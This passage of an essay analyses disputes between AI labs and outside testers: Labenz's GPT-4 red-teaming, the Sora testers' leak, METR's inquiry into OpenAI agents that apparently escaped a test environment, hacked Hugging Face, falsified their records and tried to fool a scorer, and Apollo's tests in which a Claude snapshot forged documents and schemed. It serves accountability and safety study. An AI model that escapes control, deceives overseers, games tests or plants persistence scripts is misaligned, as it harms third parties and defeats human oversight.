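In his defence, OpenAI had given him no way to raise a concern that its red-team staff wouldn't discuss (proposals for formal channels came later). He confided in a few people he trusted, who steered him towards the board and away from the press. But he could have got the same advice and introduction by saying only that he was testing an unreleased model, that the staff wouldn't discuss their safety plans, and that he wanted to know whom to approach. He said more because he also wanted to know whether his friends found the situation as worrying as he did. That was a sensible thing to want,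 but OpenAI could fairly object to the extra disclosure.

OpenAI therefore had a reason to remove Labenz, even if removal was harsh for someone who had worked unpaid for two months. It had much less reason to discredit him with the director. His indiscretion had no bearing on whether the safeguards worked, which the director could have checked in an afternoon by using the model. Instead, the director heard about Labenz's character from the OpenAI team whose work Labenz was criticising. Labenz never found out what the director did next, beyond an assurance that they would keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely.

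It also isn't clear what bothered OpenAI most. The staff cited Labenz's outside conversations, but he understood that the informant had also warned them that Labenz was considering some kind of escalation. OpenAI could have made its reason clearer by taking away his access to the model but leaving him free to talk to the director.

### Confidentiality against a duty to warn

OpenAI had good reasons to keep GPT-4 secret in 2022. Labenz himself saw the model as an immediate threat to Google, and a rival that learned of its abilities seven months early could have used that time to respond. The usual security argument for NDAs also applied, because the weakness in the safety version might have remained in the public release.

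The informant's fear of a race also had some basis. Wiblin said he had at first doubted that releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4 was good for the world, because the releases did so much to increase spending on more powerful AI. He and Labenz later came to think the releases had probably been for the best. Still, if a public launch can increase spending, a credible rumour might also increase it to some extent.

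These reasons apply to what the model could do and how to break it, but they don't explain very well why OpenAI wouldn't tell its testers whether it had any conditions for release. A competitor would gain almost nothing from learning that GPT-4 had to refuse certain requests before it could launch. Perhaps OpenAI hadn't settled its conditions yet, or the people running the red team had no authority to discuss them. In either case, those people could have referred Labenz to someone more senior.

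The case for breaking a confidence is stronger when the harm is grave and close, and when the people able to prevent it don't know about it. Labenz had good reason to think the board didn't know enough, because he had met a director who hadn't used GPT-4. He had a weaker case that the harm was grave or close, since he considered GPT-4 safe enough to release and the model he feared was perhaps 18 months away. He had also seen only three or four versions of GPT-4, which was thin evidence about where the company's safety work was heading. His concerns justified a private appeal to the board, but probably not a newspaper story.

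Labenz reached much the same conclusion. He reasoned that he could go public later but could not take back a disclosure. Waiting also protected him from a mistake, because within weeks ChatGPT showed that OpenAI's safeguards were better than he had inferred.

Labenz later came to approve of OpenAI because of things the company did or disclosed after he objected in 2022, so his change of mind doesn't show that the objection was wrong. Outsiders who see a small part of a developer's work will sometimes raise false alarms, and the developer can prevent many of these by answering questions. When he published his story, Labenz urged evaluation organisations to write protections into their agreements, and governments to stop developers from cutting off red teams for reporting concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law might not have helped him, because he hadn't alleged any illegal behaviour, which Toner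 told him in 2025 is what such law usually covers.

### The Sora testers' protest

Two years after Labenz's removal, another group of OpenAI's testers objected publicly, perhaps without first objecting in private. OpenAI had announced Sora, a text-to-video model, in February 2024 and given some artists, designers and filmmakers early access. On November 26, a group called "Sora PR Puppets" set up a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, that let anyone generate ten-second clips. At least two of the group belonged to the early-access programme, according to Data Phoenix.

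Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, explains that the artists published access to the interface that outside users use to reach Sora. They didn't release a copy of the model, which was still running under OpenAI's control, so the company could shut the leak down.

The group explained itself in an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". They wrote that they had joined on the promise of being early testers, red-teamers and creative partners, but were instead being lured into "art washing", or helping to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) quotes the letter, in which the group also told OpenAI that artists were not its "unpaid R&D".

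Besides objecting to their pay, the group complained that OpenAI had to approve any Sora clip before they could share it widely, and that only selected creators would get to screen their work. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users* reported that they also felt pressure to say only positive things. They were not against AI as such, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*.

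OpenAI rejected the accusations. In a statement reported in The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), it said that hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to prioritize. It said they took part voluntarily, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool, and only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private.

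Voluntary participation partly answers the complaint about pay, since an artist who resented the unpaid work could stop. It doesn't answer the complaint about approval. An artist content to work for free could still object that the public sees a flattering selection of clips if artists can publish only what OpenAI approves.

The page stayed up for about three hours. Digital Trends wasn't sure whether Hugging Face or OpenAI had cut it off. OpenAI apparently also blocked Sora for everyone in the early-access programme, including people not involved in the leak. By the next day more than 600 artists had signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on December 9, less than two weeks later, so the protest evidently didn't delay the launch much, if at all.

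### How a private appeal differs from a public breach

Labenz gave information to a few people, one of whom had the authority and the duty to act on it, whereas the Sora testers gave a working video generator to anyone who found the page. Most visitors probably made harmless clips, but the testers couldn't choose who visited, and some visitors might have wanted to make a convincing fake. The other early users apparently lost their access, a risk they hadn't agreed to take.

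The group also didn't need to open up Sora to make its case, because the letter set out the complaints about pay and approval. Publishing only the letter might still have broken a confidentiality agreement, but it would have exposed OpenAI's treatment of artists without releasing the product. The best argument for the leak is that few people would have read the letter without it, which is probably true, since the news reports led with the leak. But getting attention is a weak justification for handing out someone else's unreleased product over a grievance that put nobody in danger. The leak would be easier to defend if the group had first complained privately and got nowhere, but the news reports don't make clear whether it had.

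A private appeal is much easier for a company to contain. OpenAI ended Labenz's appeal with a video call, which was followed by a short note from the director. The public didn't learn for another year that a member of OpenAI's board hadn't tried GPT-4. OpenAI replied publicly to the Sora testers almost immediately, but conceded nothing.

Labenz probably had more influence on how OpenAI treated its testers, because he stayed on speaking terms with the company and it accepted some of his criticism. But that relationship also gave him a reason to keep quiet. During the red-team project he had reported a prompt that told the model to pose as a criminal and trick someone into revealing personal information. It worked on every version of GPT-4 until November 2023, when a new one refused the original wording but still complied with a subtler request. He retested the prompt with each update and emailed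 the results to OpenAI, which thanked him. He didn't tell the public, partly because he didn't want to give criminals ideas and partly because Waymark was still featured on OpenAI's website.

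## METR and Redwood Research inside OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site where the Sora testers had staged their protest. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that the agents were its own.

At the end of the month, OpenAI let three outsiders into its offices to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on August 26, gives the results and describes the investigators' terms in unusual detail. Unlike Labenz and the Sora testers, whose disputes with OpenAI began after they started work, these investigators had to decide at the outset whether the terms were good enough to accept, and people still disagree about whether they chose well. About five weeks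 after the report, OpenAI fired the employee who had been their main technical contact.

### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, joined them as a METR contractor. He had publicly urged an investigation, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started that evening. They were supposed to have two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

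As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the developer's models, worth about $400,000 in this case, to finish reviewing the records in time.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that a model had first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26, but checking whether that was the first time was out of scope. OpenAI had disclosed elsewhere that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and that they went on compromising the company's own systems after July 13, but both were also out of scope.

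The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The other six resembled questions in a plan for such investigations that METR had published the day before the agreement.

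The agreement left out other parts of METR's plan. The investigators could describe what the agents had done, but they couldn't examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also had very little scope to judge OpenAI's conduct, because they couldn't assess its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

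OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

The investigators had no access to the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped to hack another company, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the events with one condition changed to see what had caused them.

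OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much the outsiders should see. OpenAI told the Journal that Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep the outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI then put him on the team working with the investigators.

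### How the investigators got more evidence

The investigators seem to have improved their access by telling OpenAI which limitations they would have to publish without it. On the first visit they received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and about 200 more when they asked. In their first draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or what was missing. On August 3 they proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble, and invited them back to ask about the records they already had.

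On their second visit, the evaluators measured how much of the relevant activity they were missing. They took a random sample of the agents' messages, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack, and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found only three, so they wrote in their next draft that they probably had a minority of the relevant activity and could be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the evaluators had roughly 30% of the activity, and invited them back to see nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The evaluators then repeated their own test on 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them.

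The new transcripts changed the findings by showing that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators learned this only on the third visit, so a report published after the two planned days would have omitted it.

This approach probably depended on OpenAI's initial concession that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. An evaluator without that right might discover that most of the evidence was missing and be unable to say so. The approach also depended on OpenAI's goodwill, since nothing in the published terms obliged the company to invite anyone back.

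### The redaction summary statement

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms. This was somewhat looser than the arrangement for the review of its gpt-oss tests, when an NDA required OpenAI to review and approve the whole text (METR, 2025). But nearly everything the investigators learned in OpenAI's offices was non-public, so the company could have removed most of the report's substance without refusing permission to publish it.

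Under such terms, a developer might delete a fact and also object to any mention of the deletion. METR's solution is the redaction summary statement, a sentence at the top of a report in which the evaluators disclose whether anything important was removed without being noted. In this case, the investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it.

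When OpenAI removed something, the investigators tried to agree with the company on wording to tell readers about the gap. If they had failed to agree on wording for an important redaction, they would have changed the statement at the top to what METR calls a "qualified" statement. Readers would then have known that something important was missing, but not what it was.

As an invented example, suppose an agent wrote about wanting to deceive OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI deleted the passage. If the company agreed, the investigators could add a note that part of the agent's reasoning about staff was missing. If OpenAI refused, they could qualify the statement, and journalists and legislators would know to ask what the company was hiding. But if the investigators thought the passage made no difference to their conclusions, they could leave the statement unqualified, and readers would not know the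 passage had existed.

The investigators marked several redactions in the text. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and some figures about the volume of data. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased many of the rest and marked the paraphrases. They left one out entirely because they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

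An unqualified statement from METR is weaker than it may sound. In METR's earlier assessment of four companies, participants removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but METR did not qualify its statement. METR also acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. A company that expected a qualified statement could have left, because participants were allowed to withdraw silently partway through.

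Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 9. He complained that the company had "redacted many important details" about the incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. His complaint doesn't necessarily contradict the investigators, who had told readers that OpenAI redacted information about how it trained the main model. That information could matter a great deal to a senator who wants to know whether the company was reckless, but much less to someone reconstructing what the agents did over six days.

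On the same day another senator, Blumenthal (2026), asked whether OpenAI had restricted access to any information for the audit. A redaction statement cannot settle this, because investigators can report that a company cut something from their text but may not know about records it never showed them.

### The edits after OpenAI's feedback

OpenAI's comments on the report covered more than secret information. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They sent the company at least six versions in August. They made significant edits within a day of the first round of comments, and received the last round two days before publication.

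METR had said in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone. This time the investigators acknowledged that the tone had changed. They stood by their substantive claims, though fear of deterring developers had influenced some of their decisions.

The report doesn't list the individual edits, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI corrected misleading sentences or talked the investigators out of harsh but fair ones. Emphasis matters a lot in a 91-page report, because most people will read only the summary. A finding moved from page 3 to page 60 is still published, but far fewer people will hear about it. Publishing the developer's comments, with any secrets removed, would let readers judge for themselves.

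OpenAI also had an advantage in timing. It saw successive drafts of the investigators' report for more than three weeks and drew on the investigation for its own report, which came out the same day. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

### Whether to accept such terms

The investigators thanked OpenAI and wrote that the exercise set an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. Critics online objected that the team was too small and its scope too narrow, and some thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they saw how much was excluded. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, told Altman that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" didn't amount to public release, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on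 OpenAI* (2026).

The main reason to accept is that the public would otherwise have had to rely much more on OpenAI's own account. As Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that account was useful. It covered a longer period and made clear that OpenAI's monitoring had failed, but it contained none of the messages that the agents had left for one another. The outside investigators counted the agents and messages and quoted the agents' reasoning. They also found that the agents already had a way to produce answers to the test and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the automated scorer, whereas many news reports had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers.

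The report caused OpenAI considerable trouble, which is some evidence that the company hadn't neutralised it. Hawley cited the investigation when he accused OpenAI of recklessly continuing its tests, and his subcommittee opened an inquiry. METR's president testified there on September 30 that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The Journal credits the report with laying the groundwork for a national panic over AI safety.

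The main reason to refuse is that OpenAI could cite an independent investigation while few people remembered its limits. The investigation excluded most questions about the company's own responsibility. Casar's complaint suggests how this could happen. House members had asked for OpenAI's internal incident logs by August 24, and the company provided only some of them, a week late. Casar's wording implies that OpenAI had pointed to the outside investigation as a form of disclosure, although Mother Jones doesn't quote the company's side.

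The short visits also made the findings less reliable. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. It often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously. The investigators caught a number of its errors and expected there were more. They also couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but three people could not have read that much in six days.

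Whether METR and Redwood should have refused depends partly on how OpenAI would have responded. If it would have offered a wider scope, refusing would have been worth the risk. They had some bargaining power because OpenAI needed credible outsiders, having just admitted that its agents had hacked another company. But OpenAI could have hired someone less critical or published only its own report. Nobody outside the company knows which response was more likely.

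Damaging findings that remained after several rounds of comments are fairly credible, because OpenAI had both the opportunity and the motive to object to them. Reassuring findings deserve more caution. For example, the investigators found that when agents wrote about falsifying their records, they were always trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. That may well be right, but it is based on the period that OpenAI chose and on a model's summaries, which the investigators suspected were too charitable.

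The investigators were probably right to accept the terms, mostly because they published them with their findings and kept pressing for better data. Their praise for the arrangement as a precedent is harder to defend. OpenAI set a good example by showing outsiders its raw records within weeks, but if other developers copy the rest of the arrangement, each will be able to decide which of its own failures outsiders may examine.

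So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost its access because of the report. On October 22, METR published the results of another exercise at OpenAI, listed in METR's *Updates*. One employee each from METR and Redwood had spent three weeks testing the company's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI again redacted some of the findings, according to the Journal.

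### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around October 1, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were employees, not contracted evaluators, but Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. Two of the three had helped investigate the break-in, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ.

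Balesni, Korbak and Wang had all argued for keeping AI models' written reasoning readable, because it gives people a chance to see what a model is planning. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper on the subject before joining OpenAI, and Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning, and Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one. Balesni told the Journal that he had discussed his group's proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He said he had also shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt, after OpenAI authorised the two to talk.

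On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

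Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing any with anyone outside the company.

They published their accounts on October 8. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but had given him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. The Associated Press (2026) reported that he believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

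OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that its IT staff hadn't acted on her request to remove that access. According to Financial Express, she says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

The three also wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They argued that the investigation had been unprecedented, that OpenAI had been developing its internal policies for it along the way, and that Korbak had believed he was following those policies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to continue to let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders.

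OpenAI replied on October 9 that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had also found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in their letter. It said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, valued their work, and remained committed to outside assessors. A research leader had told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

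Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can raise a serious concern and also break a rule. The disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove its case. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but a company looking for a leak has good reason to worry when employees' messages to its main suspect disappear. OpenAI told the Journal that it hadn't approved Signal for this use, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

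OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear is harder to assess. Talking to Greenblatt was part of Korbak's job, and Balesni says he had permission to do so. If OpenAI had no written rule about which channels they could use, they could have broken its policies without knowing it. OpenAI's explanation of Wang's dismissal is also confusing. Wang says the company told her it was firing her for accessing the inbox, but a spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, without explaining what the problem was.

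### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI hasn't said what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It also hasn't published evidence that the three or Greenblatt were behind the story about Astra.

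OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That doesn't explain why the three received nothing in writing, though it would be a good reason not to publish the details. Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns.

The blogger thezvi thinks that firing the three for safety advocacy would have been "deeply stupid", but he accepts that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons to keep quiet. He also points to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired earlier. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action he was fired for, and thezvi thinks this made the company look worse. A company could learn from that to be vague even when it has a strong case, so OpenAI's vagueness is only weak evidence that it has a bad one.

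METR could probably clear up part of the dispute, because it knows what Korbak told its investigators. It declined to comment to NPR, and its list of publications up to November 5 contains nothing about the dismissals. A likely reason is its confidentiality policy, which bars staff from commenting on developers on the basis of non-public information. Anything useful METR could add about Korbak's messages would be non-public. METR also has reason to be careful because it wants to keep working with OpenAI and has since hired Greenblatt.

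Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with the company. But such fear would be natural even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because an unexplained firing doesn't show staff what they are allowed to do. It would also make outside evaluators' work harder. The three investigators had relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had put its data together, and the assessors whom OpenAI has since agreed to embed will need the same kind of help. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

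## Apollo Research's advice to Anthropic against a release

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most powerful model at the time, in May 2025, it also published a system card, a long report on the model and its testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version, whereas the researchers dismissed by OpenAI had to publicise their dispute themselves. Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice and noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing such reports late or not at all.

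### What Apollo tested and found

Anthropic had hired Apollo to look for blind spots in its safety tests. Apollo tested a snapshot, a copy of a model saved partway through training, for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers don't want.

The tests take place in invented workplaces. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes a test in which the snapshot tried to commit a farming company to an animal welfare strategy. It forged a "legally binding" document with signatures from regulators and shareholders, drafted a press release announcing the policy, and wrote scripts to restore its settings if anyone deleted them. It made mistakes in the scripts, and Apollo thought the plan would probably have failed even in the simulation.

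In some runs, Apollo told the model that nothing mattered except achieving its goal. In others it only stated the goal, and in one test it gave no goal. Under the forceful instructions, the snapshot schemed much more than any model Apollo had tested before. Apollo was worried that it also schemed at least occasionally on almost every test without those instructions.

Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally".

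### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic replied that it had mostly seen the same behaviour in its own tests. It called the increase over its earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning, but said that the tests were artificial, with company names like "SocialMedia Co." and instructions to pursue a goal "at any cost".

Anthropic thought the main cause was that the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts too readily. A system prompt is the text that sets up a model before a user types anything. When testers told an early version to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, for example, it went looking for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic then found that it had accidentally left out the only set of fine-tuning data that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data, and because it didn't think the omission explained everything, it also changed the training in several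 other ways. It considered the problem largely solved in the version it released.

But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on that version. It concluded from its own tests of similar scenarios that Opus 4 now behaved roughly like other models already in use. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that the company hadn't hired Apollo again for the final tests.

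Apollo tested the released model anyway and published the comparison four weeks after the launch, with Anthropic's permission. The rate of scheming had roughly halved in runs without forceful instructions, though it was still higher than for any Claude Sonnet model. The rate had not changed significantly in runs with forceful instructions.

These results only partly support Anthropic's reassurance. They also don't quite fit its explanation that the snapshot schemed mainly because it was too obedient. If that were so, the repairs should have helped most where the instructions were most forceful, but they didn't. One possible reason is that the goals Apollo gave the model were often harmless in themselves, such as promoting renewable energy, so training a model to resist harmful instructions might not affect how it pursues those goals.

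### Whether the advice was too cautious

Apollo Research wrote in the same article that it still didn't know whether its advice had been right or overly cautious. It called the advice a "soft recommendation" to investigate and do more safety training before deployment, and said that people had sometimes misunderstood it. The misunderstanding is understandable, because the original wording wasn't soft. Apollo offered replacement wording, in which it warned that everyday users would probably encounter deception and asked for an investigation and further training before deployment.

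By that standard, Anthropic did much of what Apollo wanted. It kept training the model and never sold the version Apollo objected to. In its discussion of Apollo's findings, Anthropic doesn't say whether its staff kept using that version.

Each side lacked information that the other had. Apollo didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards it planned for the release. Anthropic never received the full details of Apollo's tests, according to its later report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). An evaluator can have good reason to withhold such details, since a developer that knows a test can train its model to pass it.

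In July 2026 Apollo Research proposed that outsiders examine the whole later stage of a model's training, including intermediate versions and the developer's response to warning signs. It argued that testing only the final version won't be enough to detect scheming. An examination like that could have shown whether Anthropic had fixed the cause of the behaviour in Opus 4 or only some of its symptoms.

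Apollo's second thoughts seem more likely to have been sincere than an attempt to placate a client, because Apollo set out its reasons on both sides and published retest results that didn't make Anthropic look good. The original advice was also defensible. An evaluator that can't see the safeguards has reason to be cautious, and the developer can always reply with the missing facts.

### The withheld verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

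Anthropic gave Apollo one early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it seemed to be in a test. Its good behaviour was therefore weak evidence, because it may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real. Apollo expected that designing better experiments would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5.

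Anthropic published a summary that Apollo had co-written and endorsed. It ends with a statement that readers should not treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment (roughly, whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had the same difficulty with the same model, Opus 4.6, but chose to report its findings. After three working days of testing, it said it had found no attempts to sabotage safety research and warned that the model might behave differently outside a test. Opus 4.6 had mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of the institute's interactions, though it was right 80% of the time when asked to tell a simulated conversation from a real one.

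Both responses were honest, but the institute's was more useful to Anthropic, which had nothing to cite in Apollo's statement. Anthropic could write that the institute's findings largely corroborated its own, and a hurried reader may remember the corroboration and forget the caveats.

An evaluator that withholds a verdict has not advised against release, just as a surveyor who couldn't get into the cellar to check a house's foundation has not advised against buying the house. Apollo Research says on its *Scheming research* page, which lists its evaluations, that it "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Opus 4.6. Apollo did test the model, but stopped when it thought its existing tests had little more to show. Neither company's account suggests that Apollo considered the release wrong.

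The difference also matters to the developer. Advice against a release gives reasons the developer can answer, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it described the missing data and the repairs it had made. A withheld verdict gives no such reasons, and it delays a release only if the developer won't proceed without an outside opinion. If Apollo had refused the work, it would also have kept its name off the release, but the public wouldn't have learned how often the model had commented on being tested.

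The forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for treating the missing verdict as unimportant. That is a little unfair to the system card, where Anthropic gave the matter its own section and admitted that the testing was inconclusive. It is a fairer criticism of the release, which came 12 days after Apollo first saw the model.

Opus 4.6 is the only model on Apollo's list, which runs to July 2026, for which Apollo declined to give an assessment. In May 2026 Apollo reported findings on Meta's Muse Spark, although that model recognised tests more often than any other Apollo had seen. So test recognition alone doesn't seem to stop Apollo from reporting, and the shortage of time probably also mattered for Opus 4.6.

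### METR's objection to a staff survey

METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. One of METR's objections in 2026 concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't take over AI research, because a model that could might speed up AI development dangerously. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant automated tests that those tests could no longer settle the question, so the company relied mainly on the survey. It asked participants whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three employees said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold.

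METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) calls the result in that sentence inaccurate. METR had learned through correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question, though Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR suggested reporting that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one hadn't answered directly.

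METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review. It published both versions and recommended the original, so that readers could see what it had objected to. METR (2026) also called the evidence as a whole inadequate, and the expected correction didn't change that judgment. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it immediately, they might have meant 1% or 49%. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, METR noted, though METR saw no sign that the company had pressed them hard.

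METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, but it also had its own tests and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research. METR published its review in May, three months after Opus 4.6 was released. Evidence from public use isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a new model.

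METR began its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) six days after the release. Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR's final review still included its main objection, that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised that it was being tested.

Anthropic had the right to veto both 2026 reviews and didn't use it. METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about the model's training. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so a veto would have been noticeable. But METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in both reviews, as it had in its 2025 review of Opus 4. So, as with OpenAI, nobody outside the company knows how it would treat a harsher verdict.

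### Who decides and who publishes

Apollo and METR could advise Anthropic but could not stop a release. For Opus 4, Anthropic treated outside assessments as one of several sources of evidence, and its chief executive and the officer in charge of its safety policy decided what level of safeguards the model needed.

Anthropic also controlled when the public heard about the advice. It published Apollo's objection on the day it released the model, so outsiders had no chance to argue about it beforehand. Apollo needed Anthropic's permission for its later comparison because it included the unreleased snapshot. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a recommendation that was bound to attract press coverage. A less candid developer could have left it out and had a more reassuring system card, so readers who compare developers by their system cards may penalise the honest ones.

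Developers can also avoid outside objections by not requesting a review. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a 2026 forum post that relies on public evidence, agrees with Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace the rare experts needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon. However, the reviewers were highly concerned that Anthropic hadn't asked outsiders to assess that risk, even though it had given outsiders a near-final version to test for other risks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company's safety decisions, can request an outside review of its risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

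### Whether Anthropic tolerated dissent or found it cheap

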